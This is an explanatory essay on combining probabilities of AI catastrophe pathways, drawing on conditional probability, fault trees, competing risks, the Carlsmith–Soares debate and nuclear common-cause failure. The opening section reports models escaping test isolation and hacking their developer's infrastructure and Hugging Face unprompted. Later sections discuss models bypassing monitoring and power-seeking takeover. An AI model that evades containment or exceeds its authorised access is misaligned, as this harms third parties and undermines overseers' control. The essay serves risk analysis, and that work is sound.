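# Modeling how AI catastrophe pathways depend on one another

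## Why AI risks are listed separately, and what a list leaves out

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will contribute to harm on an enormous scale, such as millions of deaths or a breakdown of the political order. Researchers, companies and regulators usually divide this risk into pathways, which are causal sequences that lead from a source of danger to a catastrophe. Examples include the misuse of a model to make a weapon and the loss of human control over a model. Most assessments cover the pathways one at a time, but many pathways share causes, one catastrophe can set off another, and a single safeguard (a technical or institutional barrier meant to stop a pathway) may protect against several of them. Two events are dependent when the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. Nuclear engineers and statisticians have studied dependent failures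 for decades, and their methods can be used to combine the AI pathways in a joint model, which gives a probability to every combination of pathways occurring or not occurring.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. Separately, OpenAI was finding that Astra, a model still in development, had become very good at hacking. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, gave the model the company's highest rating for cyber capability,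 "Critical". With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

This gain in skill affected several risks that most lists keep separate. Criminals could use such a model to steal credentials and exploit software flaws faster, which is a misuse risk. A model that misbehaves on its own does more damage if it can also break into systems, which is a loss-of-control risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made this point about deception, unauthorized access and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the intended task). The gain also weakened the company's defences against other risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its public rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had warned of models that can both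 hack and work for long stretches without human direction. Such models might bypass monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and so "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". Those risks include biological weapons, which have no obvious connection to hacking.

A shared driver is an upstream condition that changes the probability of several pathways at once. A rise in AI capability raises several risks together even when forecasters expect it. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, wrote that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack of this kind.

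### How the main lists divide the subject

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published one of the most widely used lists of AI risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Hendrycks directs, has summarized its four categories. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, through engineered pandemics, propaganda or surveillance. AI race is the competition that pushes states and companies to develop AI in haste and hand control to it. Organizational risks are accidents, leaks and thefts at AI developers. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue flawed goals, seek power or resist shutdown.

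The MIT AI Risk Repository is designed for breadth. It documents more than 1,600 risks, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). The repository sorts them by who causes the risk (humans or AI systems), when it emerges (in development or after deployment) and whether anyone intended the outcome. Grey and Segerie note that many entries do not fit cleanly into a single category.

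Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*).

Companies mostly sort AI risks by what a model can do, because they can test that before release. In December 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, persuasion and model autonomy. By April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion and split autonomy into three parts. It tracked one of them, AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. It put the other two, acting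 alone over long periods and replicating without human help, in a second tier of "research categories", which also included nuclear and radiological threats and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

OpenAI has a second list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to satisfy Californian and European law and uses the same four headings as the EU Code. It treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control and gives manipulation its own category. It also covers less severe incidents, those that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A probability for "cyber risk" would therefore describe a different event under each document.

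Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish their own frameworks. Chin finds that company frameworks generally rest on capability assessments, and reports consensus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behavior at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Beyond this core, Chin calls the coverage and categorization in the literature "fairly subjective", which seems right, since one company can categorize the same risks in two ways.

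### What the lists are good for

The lists still serve their main purpose well, which is to divide work. A virologist can judge whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, and a network engineer can judge whether it breaks into a hardened server, but few people can judge both. OpenAI sets a threshold and requirements for each category it tracks. If a model reaches the "High" level in biology, for example, the company requires safeguards against misuse before external release. If it reaches that level in cybersecurity, the company also requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice.

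Categories also help identify remedies. CAIS recommends biosecurity and restricted access against malicious use, international coordination against racing, and audits and a chief risk officer against organizational failure. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, to find where someone could intervene. Specific categories help regulators hold companies responsible too, because it is much easier to ask a company whether it assessed CBRN risk than whether it assessed "AI risk".

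For these uses, it hardly matters if two headings overlap or if the risks they name are correlated. It starts to matter when someone assigns a probability to each heading and combines the probabilities.

### Double counting, misplaced causes and false independence

A list can fail as a probability model in three ways that people often run together, and each calls for its own repair.

Overlapping categories lead to double counting. Under the EU's headings, the Hugging Face incident could count as cyber offence, because a computer attack took place, or as loss of control, because the models evaded their developer's controls. Under the headings of Hendrycks and colleagues, it could also count as an organizational accident. CAIS places the deliberate release of rogue agents under malicious use and gives the example of ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent that a developer built on GPT-4 in 2023 with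 the aim of "destroying humanity". Had it succeeded, the result would also have fit under rogue AIs. An analyst who gives each of two such categories 3% and reports a total of 6% has counted some of the same futures twice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that many entries in the MIT repository overlap, so the repository contains fewer than 1,600 separate risks. To avoid double counting, an analyst can either assign every event to one category by a fixed rule, such as the intention behind the first step, or estimate the overlap and subtract it.

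Another problem arises when a list puts a cause beside its effects, and "AI race" is the clearest case. CAIS lists it alongside "rogue AIs," but explains the danger of rogue AIs partly by developers who put speed before safety. Asking which is more likely is a little like comparing the probability of icy roads with that of a car crash. CAIS also includes some catastrophes under "AI race," such as a "flash war" in which automated weapons escalate a minor accident. Splitting the category solves this by treating competitive pressure as a shared cause of other pathways and keeping automated war on the list as a pathway.

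Grey and Segerie do something close to this. They keep misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as categories and separately list "risk amplifiers", including races, corporate indifference and coordination failures, that make every category more likely and more severe. They also count accidents as amplifiers, which is less convincing because an accident can itself be the catastrophe. OpenAI's self-improvement category is similar to an amplifier. The company fears self-improvement mainly because faster AI research would create new capabilities and risks faster than its oversight could handle. Including it is harmless in a list of capabilities to measure, but would be a problem if the list were of catastrophes to add up.

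Even after an analyst has removed every overlap and moved every driver upstream, the analysis can still go wrong by treating the remaining events as independent. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen and the escape of a model from its developer are distinct events with different actors, and neither need cause the other. But both are more likely in a year when capabilities jump or companies cut short their tests. Redefining the categories can't remove this connection, because it comes from real shared causes, so the analyst has to estimate it.

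The people who write the lists know that the entries are connected. Hendrycks's later textbook, AISES, warns in *Discussion of Connections Between Risks* that addressing each AI risk in isolation would be a mistake. OpenAI writes some connections into its rules. If a model shows long-range autonomy and reaches a High level in any tracked category, the company asks for a report on safeguards against misalignment. If a model can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards must still hold given that ability. These rules do not specify how strongly the risks depend on one another.

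### Events, probabilities and trees

To measure the strength of a connection, an analyst first has to turn the headings into events that either happen or do not happen within a stated period. Chin's scheme helps by separating the hazard (a model with CBRN capabilities) from the event (the release of an agent) and the consequence (mass injury and loss of life). Under this scheme, most company categories name hazards. Jackson and colleagues also argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves.

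Consider one imaginary developer over one year, with figures invented for easy arithmetic. Let *misuse* be the event that a customer breaks into an outside network with the developer's model, and *escape* the event that the model does so by itself during a test. There is a 20% chance that the model reaches a critical level of hacking skill that year. If it does, misuse has a probability of 40% and escape 30%. If it does not, the figures are 10% and 5%. These are conditional probabilities: each holds given some condition. The marginal probability of an event is the average over the conditions, weighted by how likely each condition is:

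P(misuse) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16

P(escape) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

A list of risks with numbers attached would show only the 16% and the 10%. Two events are independent if news of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, or equivalently if the probability of both is the product of their marginals, here 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.016. Assume that skill is the only thing connecting the two events, so that they are independent once the skill level is fixed. Then the probability of both is

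P(misuse and escape) = 0.2 × 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.028

and the probability of escape given misuse is 0.028 / 0.16, or 17.5%. News of misuse lifts the probability of escape from 10% to 17.5% although neither event causes the other. The news is evidence about the model: it raises the probability that the model has reached the critical level from 20% to 50%.

Mutually exclusive events are strongly dependent, since each rules out the other, though exclusivity is easy to confuse with independence. If an analyst redefined misuse and escape so that they could never both occur, the probability of both would be zero, not the 0.016 that independence implies.

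Engineers break such events down further with two kinds of diagram. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study, a report on American nuclear plants that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A fault tree starts from an unwanted "top event" and works back to combinations of causes. Here the top event is that the model breaks into an outside network. Below it is an OR gate, whose output occurs if any of its inputs occurs. Its inputs are misuse and escape. Below each of those is an AND gate, whose output occurs only if all of its inputs occur. Misuse requires that a customer tries, that the filter on harmful requests fails, and that the developer's monitoring fails to stop the attack in time. Escape requires that the model tries, that the sandbox fails, and that the same monitoring fails.

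An event tree runs forward from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard. Here the initiating event is the model's attempt to break out, which has a 50% probability over the year. Given an attempt, the sandbox holds 60% of the time. If it fails, monitoring stops the model half the time. So an attempt has a 60% chance of being contained by the sandbox, a 20% chance of being stopped by monitoring, and a 20% chance of succeeding. Multiplying the chance of success by the 50% chance of an attempt gives the 10% for escape. Each branch's probability is conditional on the branches before it, so an event tree can handle dependence along one sequence. But it doesn't connect that sequence to a tree drawn separately for misuse.

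The fault tree can reveal part of that connection through its cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to bring about the top event, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. This tree has two minimal cut sets:

- customer tries, filter fails, monitoring fails
- model tries, sandbox fails, monitoring fails

Adding "sandbox fails" to the upper set would still give a cut set, but no longer a minimal one. Monitoring failure appears in both the upper and lower sets. It would have no obvious place in a list with separate entries for misuse and loss of control, though better monitoring would lower both risks.

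Putting numbers through the gates takes two rules:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The AND rule reduces to multiplying the marginals only if the events are independent. The OR rule subtracts the probability that both events occur, because adding the marginals counts that case twice. Dependence changes this probability, so it also changes the total.

Modelers often skip the conditional probabilities. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and that this assumption "is rarely justified". It is appealing because it sets every correlation to zero. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has forty-five. Without the assumption, an analyst who has struggled to defend ten parameter values would have to defend forty-five correlations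 as well.

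## How dependence changes the total probability

Setting every correlation to zero pushes some totals up and others down. For misuse and escape at the imaginary developer, the OR rule gives

P(misuse or escape) = 0.16 + 0.10 − 0.028 = 0.232

whereas independence, with an overlap of only 0.016, would give 0.244. The shared driver raises the probability of both by 1.2 percentage points and lowers the probability of at least one by the same amount. This trade is exact for any two events with fixed marginal probabilities, because whatever moves into the overlap has to come out of the total.

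Dependence is positive when two events occur together more often than independence implies, and negative when they do so less often. Under positive dependence, an analyst who assumes independence overstates the chance that at least one pathway occurs, and understates both the chance that several pathways occur and the chance that every safeguard on one pathway fails.

### From two events to many

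For three events, the OR rule becomes

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

Adding the three marginals counts every pairwise overlap twice, so the formula subtracts each one once. That removes the triple overlap once too often, so the formula adds it back. This is the inclusion–exclusion rule. Its signs keep alternating as events are added, and with five events it has 31 terms.

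The higher terms matter. Three events can be positively correlated in every pair and still be more likely to produce at least one occurrence than independent events would be, if the triple overlap is large enough. A single shared driver rules this out, provided that its bad state makes every pathway more likely and that the pathways are independent once the state is known. The reason is that "no pathway occurs" is itself an AND: the first does not occur, and the second does not, and so on. A calm year favours all of these non-events at once. In symbols, if pathway *i* has probability pᵢ in a given state of the driver, then

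P(none) = average over states of (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

and the average of a product of quantities that rise and fall together is at least the product of their averages. The same argument applied to p₁p₂…pₙ shows that the driver also makes it more likely that all the pathways occur.

An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can still limit the answer with the Fréchet bounds, which the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935. For *n* events:

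- P(at least one) is no smaller than the largest marginal, and no larger than the sum of the marginals (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1).
- P(all) is no larger than the smallest marginal, and no smaller than the sum of the marginals minus (n − 1) (or 0, if that is negative).

The probability of at least one of misuse and escape can be anywhere from 16% to 26%, and the probability of both can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The probability of at least one is lowest when escape happens only in years when misuse also happens, and highest when the two never happen in the same year.

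Assuming independence can cause a much larger error in the probability that several safeguards all fail than in the probability that at least one pathway occurs. If three pathways each have a probability of 10%, independence gives a 27.1% chance that at least one occurs. This is close to the upper bound of 30%, and the lower bound is 10%, so the assumption can overstate the true figure by a factor of less than three. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independence gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail. This is close to the lower bound of zero, but the true figure could be as high as 10%, a hundred times the estimate. Nuclear engineers introduced the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also affect its duplicates, to correct this second kind of error.

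### Five pathways and one hidden driver

Suppose that five pathways each have a 5% probability over some period. A hidden driver, such as a race between developers, is in a bad state with probability 0.2, and each pathway then has a probability of 21%. Otherwise the state is calm and each has a probability of 1%. The figures are invented, and they average out correctly: 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.05. Within each state the pathways are independent, so

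P(at least one) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.79⁵) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.99⁵) = 0.2 × 0.692 + 0.8 × 0.049 = 0.178

| | Independent | Shared driver | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one pathway occurs | 22.6% | 17.8% | 5% to 25% |
| Two or more occur | 2.3% | 5.7% | 0 to 12.5% |
| All five occur | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 12,000 | 0 to 5% |
| Average number that occur | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The shared driver lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by about five percentage points, more than doubles the chance of two or more, and makes all five catastrophes occurring together about 260 times more likely. It has these effects even though the correlation between any two pathways is only about 0.13, which many people would dismiss as weak.

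It would be a mistake to conclude that shared drivers make the world safer than a list suggests. The comparison holds the marginals at 5%, and an expert who pictures an ordinary year may never arrive at 5%. That expert judges each pathway in the calm state and writes down 1%, which is a conditional probability presented as a marginal one. Five such entries give a total of 4.9%, little more than a quarter of the correct 17.8%. This error is larger than the one from assuming independence, and it goes the other way. In the bad state the total is 69%, so finding out which state holds would tell a decision-maker far more than any refinement of the average. (Real pathways have several drivers, which takes a network to represent.)

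The last row of the table is the same in every column because expected losses add up the same way however the pathways depend on one another. If each catastrophe kills 10 million people, and two kill 20 million, the expected loss is 5 × 0.05 × 10 million = 2.5 million lives. Dependence does change how the losses are spread across periods. With the driver, more periods have no catastrophe, but periods with at least one average 1.4 catastrophes, compared with 1.1 under independence.

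Losses may not be additive, though. A second catastrophe could do more harm if the first has already overwhelmed hospitals and governments. If every catastrophe after the first kills twice as many people as it otherwise would, the expected loss is about 2.7 million lives under independence and 3.2 million with the driver. Human extinction, by contrast, can happen only once, so the relevant probability is that of at least one such event, and the sum of the probabilities overstates it.

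### What removing one risk is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord combined risks of this final kind in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which threaten to permanently destroy humanity's potential. He estimated the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, and the total from all sources at one in six.

Removing the risk from AI would lower the total only by the probability that an AI catastrophe occurs and no other does, which those two figures do not determine. If an AI catastrophe never coincided with another, removing the risk would cut the total by the full 10 points, from 16.7% to 6.7%. If it were independent of the others, the cut would be 9.3 points. If it occurred only in futures where another catastrophe would have happened anyway, the total would not change.

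According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, Ord recommends comparing the results under three assumptions (independent, fully correlated and fully anti-correlated risks). The notes quote him as expecting "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". If he is right, removing the AI risk would lower the total by less than 9.3 points, though the two published figures aren't enough to calculate how much less.

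Even when two risks are independent, the benefit of reducing one depends on the size of the other. If the risks leave survival chances of s₁ and s₂, the overall chance of survival is s₁ × s₂, so taking one percentage point off the first risk adds only s₂ points to survival. Taking a point off the larger risk therefore helps slightly more, because the gain is multiplied by the higher of the two survival chances. The philosopher Adam Elga describes a case in which one risk leaves an 80% chance of survival, and reducing that risk does about 24% more for overall survival than the alternative intervention. Elga agrees that the difference is modest when each risk leaves a survival chance above 90%, and credits Ord with noticing that it almost vanishes for very small risks. The effect is much greater for large risks. If two independent risks are 50% each, removing one raises survival from 25% to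 50%, and removing the other then raises it to 100%.

Reducing a shared driver can lower the total probability more than eliminating any single pathway. In the five-pathway example, eliminating one pathway lowers the total by 2.4 percentage points (it would be 4.1 under independence). Halving the probability of the driver's bad state lowers it by 6.4 points, and keeping the driver permanently calm lowers it by 12.9. Ord treats war between great powers as a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes existential catastrophes more likely without necessarily being one. Ord guesses that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. Since Ord puts the total risk at one in six, that tenth is about 1.7 points, which is more than most of the specific risks in Ord's book.

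*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay from the same community of researchers, criticizes *The Precipice* and the wider field for treating hazards as almost independent. The criticism is fair to Ord's list of risks, which gives a probability for each, but less fair to the treatment of great-power war.

Dependence causes more difficulty for Ord's advice on how to divide resources. When nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, Ord would give each a share "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". *A critique of The Precipice*, which four readers wrote as a red-teaming exercise, judges Ord's mathematics of combining risks to be very solid but objects to this rule. It traces the rule to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt that states it as a conjecture, and faults Ord for barely trying to estimate how tractable each risk is. Dependence also makes "contribution" ambiguous. In the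 five-pathway example, each pathway contributes 5 points if measured by its marginal probability, but 2.4 if measured by how much removing it would lower the total. By the second measure the driver contributes 12.9 points, so the driver and the five pathways together contribute about 25, which is more than the total of 17.8 and so can't be divided into shares on a pie chart.

Some drivers push two pathways in opposite directions. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how AI could go wrong, warns that a measure against one scenario may amplify another. In its main example, some risks are a reason to restrict frontier models to trusted parties, while the risk of concentrated power is a reason to spread access widely. Suppose that tight control makes misuse 1% likely and a seizure of power 9% likely, that open access reverses the figures, and that the two policies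 are equally probable. Each marginal is then 5%. The chance of at least one of the two outcomes is 9.9%, close to the 9.75% under independence, because it can never exceed the sum of the marginals, 10%. A government that switched from open access to tight control would cut misuse from 9% to 1% but leave the total unchanged. Someone assessing misuse alone would see a large improvement and miss the equal rise in the risk of a seizure of power.

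### When the first catastrophe is the last

A catastrophe that ends civilization prevents all the others. Statisticians call this competing risks, a term from the study of mortality, where a patient who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of cancer. They describe it using hazards. A pathway's hazard is its rate of occurrence per unit of time among cases in which no such catastrophe has happened yet. Under this definition, the hazards of different pathways add up to the total hazard, whether or not the pathways are dependent.

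Two final pathways with constant hazards of 1% and 2% a year have a total hazard of 3% a year. The chance of avoiding both for 30 years is e^(−0.03 × 30), or 40.7%, so the chance of a final catastrophe is 59.3%. The 1% pathway supplies a third of the hazard, so it accounts for a third of that chance, or 19.8%. If someone removed the other pathway and the 1% hazard stayed the same, the chance of a catastrophe through the remaining pathway would rise to 25.9%, because it would have more time in which to occur.

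Statisticians call the 19.8% a crude probability and the 25.9% a net probability. A statement such as "the risk from AI this century is 10%" could mean either. If all the entries on a list are crude probabilities of final catastrophes, the catastrophes are mutually exclusive and the analyst can add the probabilities. To combine net probabilities, the analyst has to make an assumption about dependence.

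The step from 19.8% to 25.9% assumes that removing one pathway leaves the other's hazard unchanged. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this assumption cannot be tested with records of first events. In the paper's example, each laboratory animal has a potential survival time for every cause of death, meaning the age at which it would die if that cause were the only one. The experimenter sees only the shortest of these times and its cause. These data give the rate of death from each cause, at each age, among the animals still alive. A set of independent causes with these rates as their hazards would reproduce the data perfectly, however strongly the real causes depend on each other. A good fit between an independent model and the data is therefore not evidence that the causes are independent.

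The mistake can be large. In an example from the paper, the probability that both potential survival times exceed t₁ and t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

The last term creates negative dependence, meaning that animals that would resist one disease for longer die sooner of the other. If the first disease were the only cause of death, 37% of animals would be alive at age 10 (the units are arbitrary). An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14%, even with unlimited data. Positive dependence produces the opposite error. The survivors are then hardier than average, so each disease looks milder than it would be alone, and the analyst overestimates the benefit of curing one of them.

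Later work qualifies this result slightly. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, discuss bounds by Peterson that limit each net probability without any assumption about dependence. In the 30-year example, the net probability of the 1% pathway can lie anywhere in a wide range, from its crude probability of 19.8% up to 59.3%. The upper bound would require that every case the other pathway ended first would also have ended through this one within the 30 years. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, established conditions under which data on explanatory variables can be used to identify the dependence in two common families of models. The equivalent for AI would be a measured condition that shifts the hazards of pathways by different amounts across many comparable cases.

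No final catastrophe has been recorded, and nobody would survive one to study it. But several smaller AI incidents can happen in the same year, and investigators can record them all. Tsiatis concluded that a realistic analysis must examine the biology more closely than potential survival times allow. For AI, the equivalent is a causal account of how one pathway affects another.

### Carlsmith's chain and Soares's hurdles

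The best-known numerical dispute about AI risk turns on how to combine probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one pathway, a takeover by misaligned AI before 2070, into six conditions and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
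2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

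Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six conditions gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who thinks models such as Astra have made the first two conditions certain would multiply only the other four probabilities and get about 10%.

Each of these figures is conditional on those before it, so multiplying them does not assume independence. But true conditional probabilities are hard to produce. Carlsmith concedes that people may fail to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and may therefore treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He also calls his estimate a lower bound, since AI systems could take power without meeting all six conditions. The result ranges from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones.

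In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI alignment, argued that splitting an argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities biases the total downwards. According to Soares, someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so the total for *n* steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own figures for a three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. Soares's quick guesses for the six-step version gave only 69%, which Soares took as a sign that the same bias had affected them.

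Soares's explanation is a shared driver, though the comments do not use the term. If the first two or three steps on a list come true, some underlying force has probably been at work, and it should make the later steps much more likely. Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40% for the third, fourth and fifth conditions were really averages over all worlds in which the first two hold, and that the competence of governments and companies affects all three. Competent and incompetent worlds are equally likely, and the three probabilities are 70%, 90% and 70% in an incompetent world and 10%, 40% and 10% in a competent one. The averages have not changed, but the probability that all three conditions hold rises from 10% to 22%, and the final answer from 5% to 11%. Failing to condition properly could thus halve the estimate. Getting from 5% to 77%,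 however, also requires disagreeing about the conditions themselves, as Soares does about the difficulty of alignment and the value of early warnings.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive, meaning that everything in them has to happen, such as a prediction that lightning will strike someone while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. Where an underlying factor does link the steps, a good argument should state it as a separate premise. Carlsmith suggested fast AI progress and general incompetence as candidates, but saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives. Stating the factor seems better than cutting the number of steps, which reduces the drift that worries Soares but leaves assumptions unstated, because people can then debate the factor's probability.

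Soares also showed that survival can be described as a series of conditions that must all hold. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is easy, and the research culture takes the problem seriously. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. These numbers were illustrations, not Soares's estimates. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) extends the idea to a long list of conditions. The state of the world has to allow a safe deployment, researchers have to solve the technical problem in time, and the organization that gets there first has to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. Failing to meet one condition can be enough for ruin, so ruin can happen in many ways, and Soares puts its probability above 90%.

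The central result applies to this list too. Survival requires clearing every hurdle, so positive dependence between the hurdles makes survival more likely than the product of the separate chances. Soares accepts this, and names humanity's general competence as the main common factor. If there are ten independent hurdles, each with a 70% chance of being cleared, the probability of survival is 3%. If instead the world is equally likely to be competent, with a 95% chance of clearing each hurdle, or incompetent, with a 45% chance, the average chance per hurdle is still 70% but the probability of survival rises to 30%. Correlation therefore raises Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe and lowers Soares's, so correcting both would bring them closer together.

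Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates would still differ, because Soares thinks a competent world is unlikely, citing the American government's response to COVID-19. If the probability of a competent world in the example is 10% instead of 50%, the probability of survival falls back to 6%. Carlsmith expects more from corrective action after early disasters, and points to the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

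Another disagreement is about whether the hurdles are necessary. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three requirements in the shorter chain. Soares grants that some items on the longer list trade off, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. A commenter on the 2022 post, titotal, pointed out that the model depends on an unlisted premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity.

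A realistic model would use both AND and OR gates. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes a simple disaster that occurs if C₁ and C₂ both hold, or if C₃ does. In such a tree, it is hard to guess whether assuming independence overstates or understates the probability of disaster. Suppose each condition has a 30% probability overall, but a shared driver makes it 50% in half of cases and 10% in the other half. The driver raises the chance that C₁ and C₂ both hold from 9% to 13%, but it also makes them more likely to coincide with C₃. The two effects almost cancel, and the probability of disaster rises only from 36.3% to 36.7%.

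## Common-cause failure models from nuclear safety

Nuclear reactors have two or more copies of much of their safety equipment, so that one can fail without causing an accident. If each of two pumps fails to start one time in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both should fail one time in a million. Reactor analysts stopped trusting this calculation because duplicate parts usually come from the same factory, sit in the same building and depend on the same maintenance crew.

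Much of the early worry was about the scram, the rapid insertion of control rods that shuts a reactor down. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* recounts that in February 1969 a safety consultant named E. P. Epler pointed out that a common cause could prevent a scram. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later estimated from operating experience that a scram would fail on between one demand in 10,000 and one in 100,000. It calculated that this meant about two potentially serious events in every 10,000 years of reactor operation, 200 times the limit it proposed, and it discussed a second, independent shutdown system as a remedy. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, was less worried. According to *Anticipated transients without scram*, an article about its work, the models predicted more failures than had happened, yet still showed scram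 failure to be an insignificant part of accident risk.

### Two breakers at Salem

On February 22, 1983, operators starting up Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shut the reactor down by hand at 20% power. The automatic system had also sent a shutdown signal, but both reactor trip breakers had failed to open. These switches cut the power holding up the control rods, and because the two are in series, either one could have shut the reactor down alone. According to the NRC, investigators concentrated on why the operators had stepped in and did not notice the double failure. Three days later, at 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low, both breakers failed again, and an operator shut the reactor down after 25 seconds.

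The same small part had jammed in both breakers. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* identified it as the undervoltage trip attachment, which is meant to open the breaker when the protection system sends its signal. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributed the jamming to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The manual shutdown worked because it opened the same breakers through a different device, the shunt trip. A third breaker with the same attachment and maintenance might well have jammed too.

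Nobody was hurt, and the NRC judged that the events posed no serious threat to the public. But if the reactor had been at full power, the pressure in the reactor system would have risen considerably unless the operators had acted promptly.

*Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* mentions earlier warnings, in the form of reports to the NRC and the manufacturer Westinghouse that just one breaker of a pair had failed. Such a report would be irrelevant to the other breaker if failures were independent, but if they share a cause, it is a reason to inspect the other breaker at once. The NRC accordingly assigned the remaining channel a conditional probability of failure when it analyzed a January 1983 reactor trip during which one of two trip channels was out of action.

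### Root causes and coupling factors

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from one cause that reaches them all. For the database of such events that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the NRC, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, list four criteria:

1. Two or more components fail, or deteriorate, at the same plant and in the same system.
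2. They do so close enough in time to put the system's task in doubt.
3. The failures result from a single shared cause, and a coupling mechanism links the components.
4. The trouble does not come from equipment outside the components' defined boundary.

The Salem breakers meet all four criteria. The last criterion excludes cases such as two pumps that stop because their shared power supply has failed. An analyst can include that supply in the fault tree as an input to both pumps, and would then count its failure twice by also treating it as a common-cause failure.

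The NRC's 1998 guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485, distinguish the root cause of a failure, which is the basic reason a component fails, from the coupling factor, which lets that cause affect several components. At Salem the cause was poor maintenance, and the breakers were coupled because they shared the same design and maintenance. The guidelines also list hardware, function, installation and environment as possible coupling factors. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because better maintenance makes each breaker less likely to fail, while a different trip device in one of them makes them less likely to fail together.

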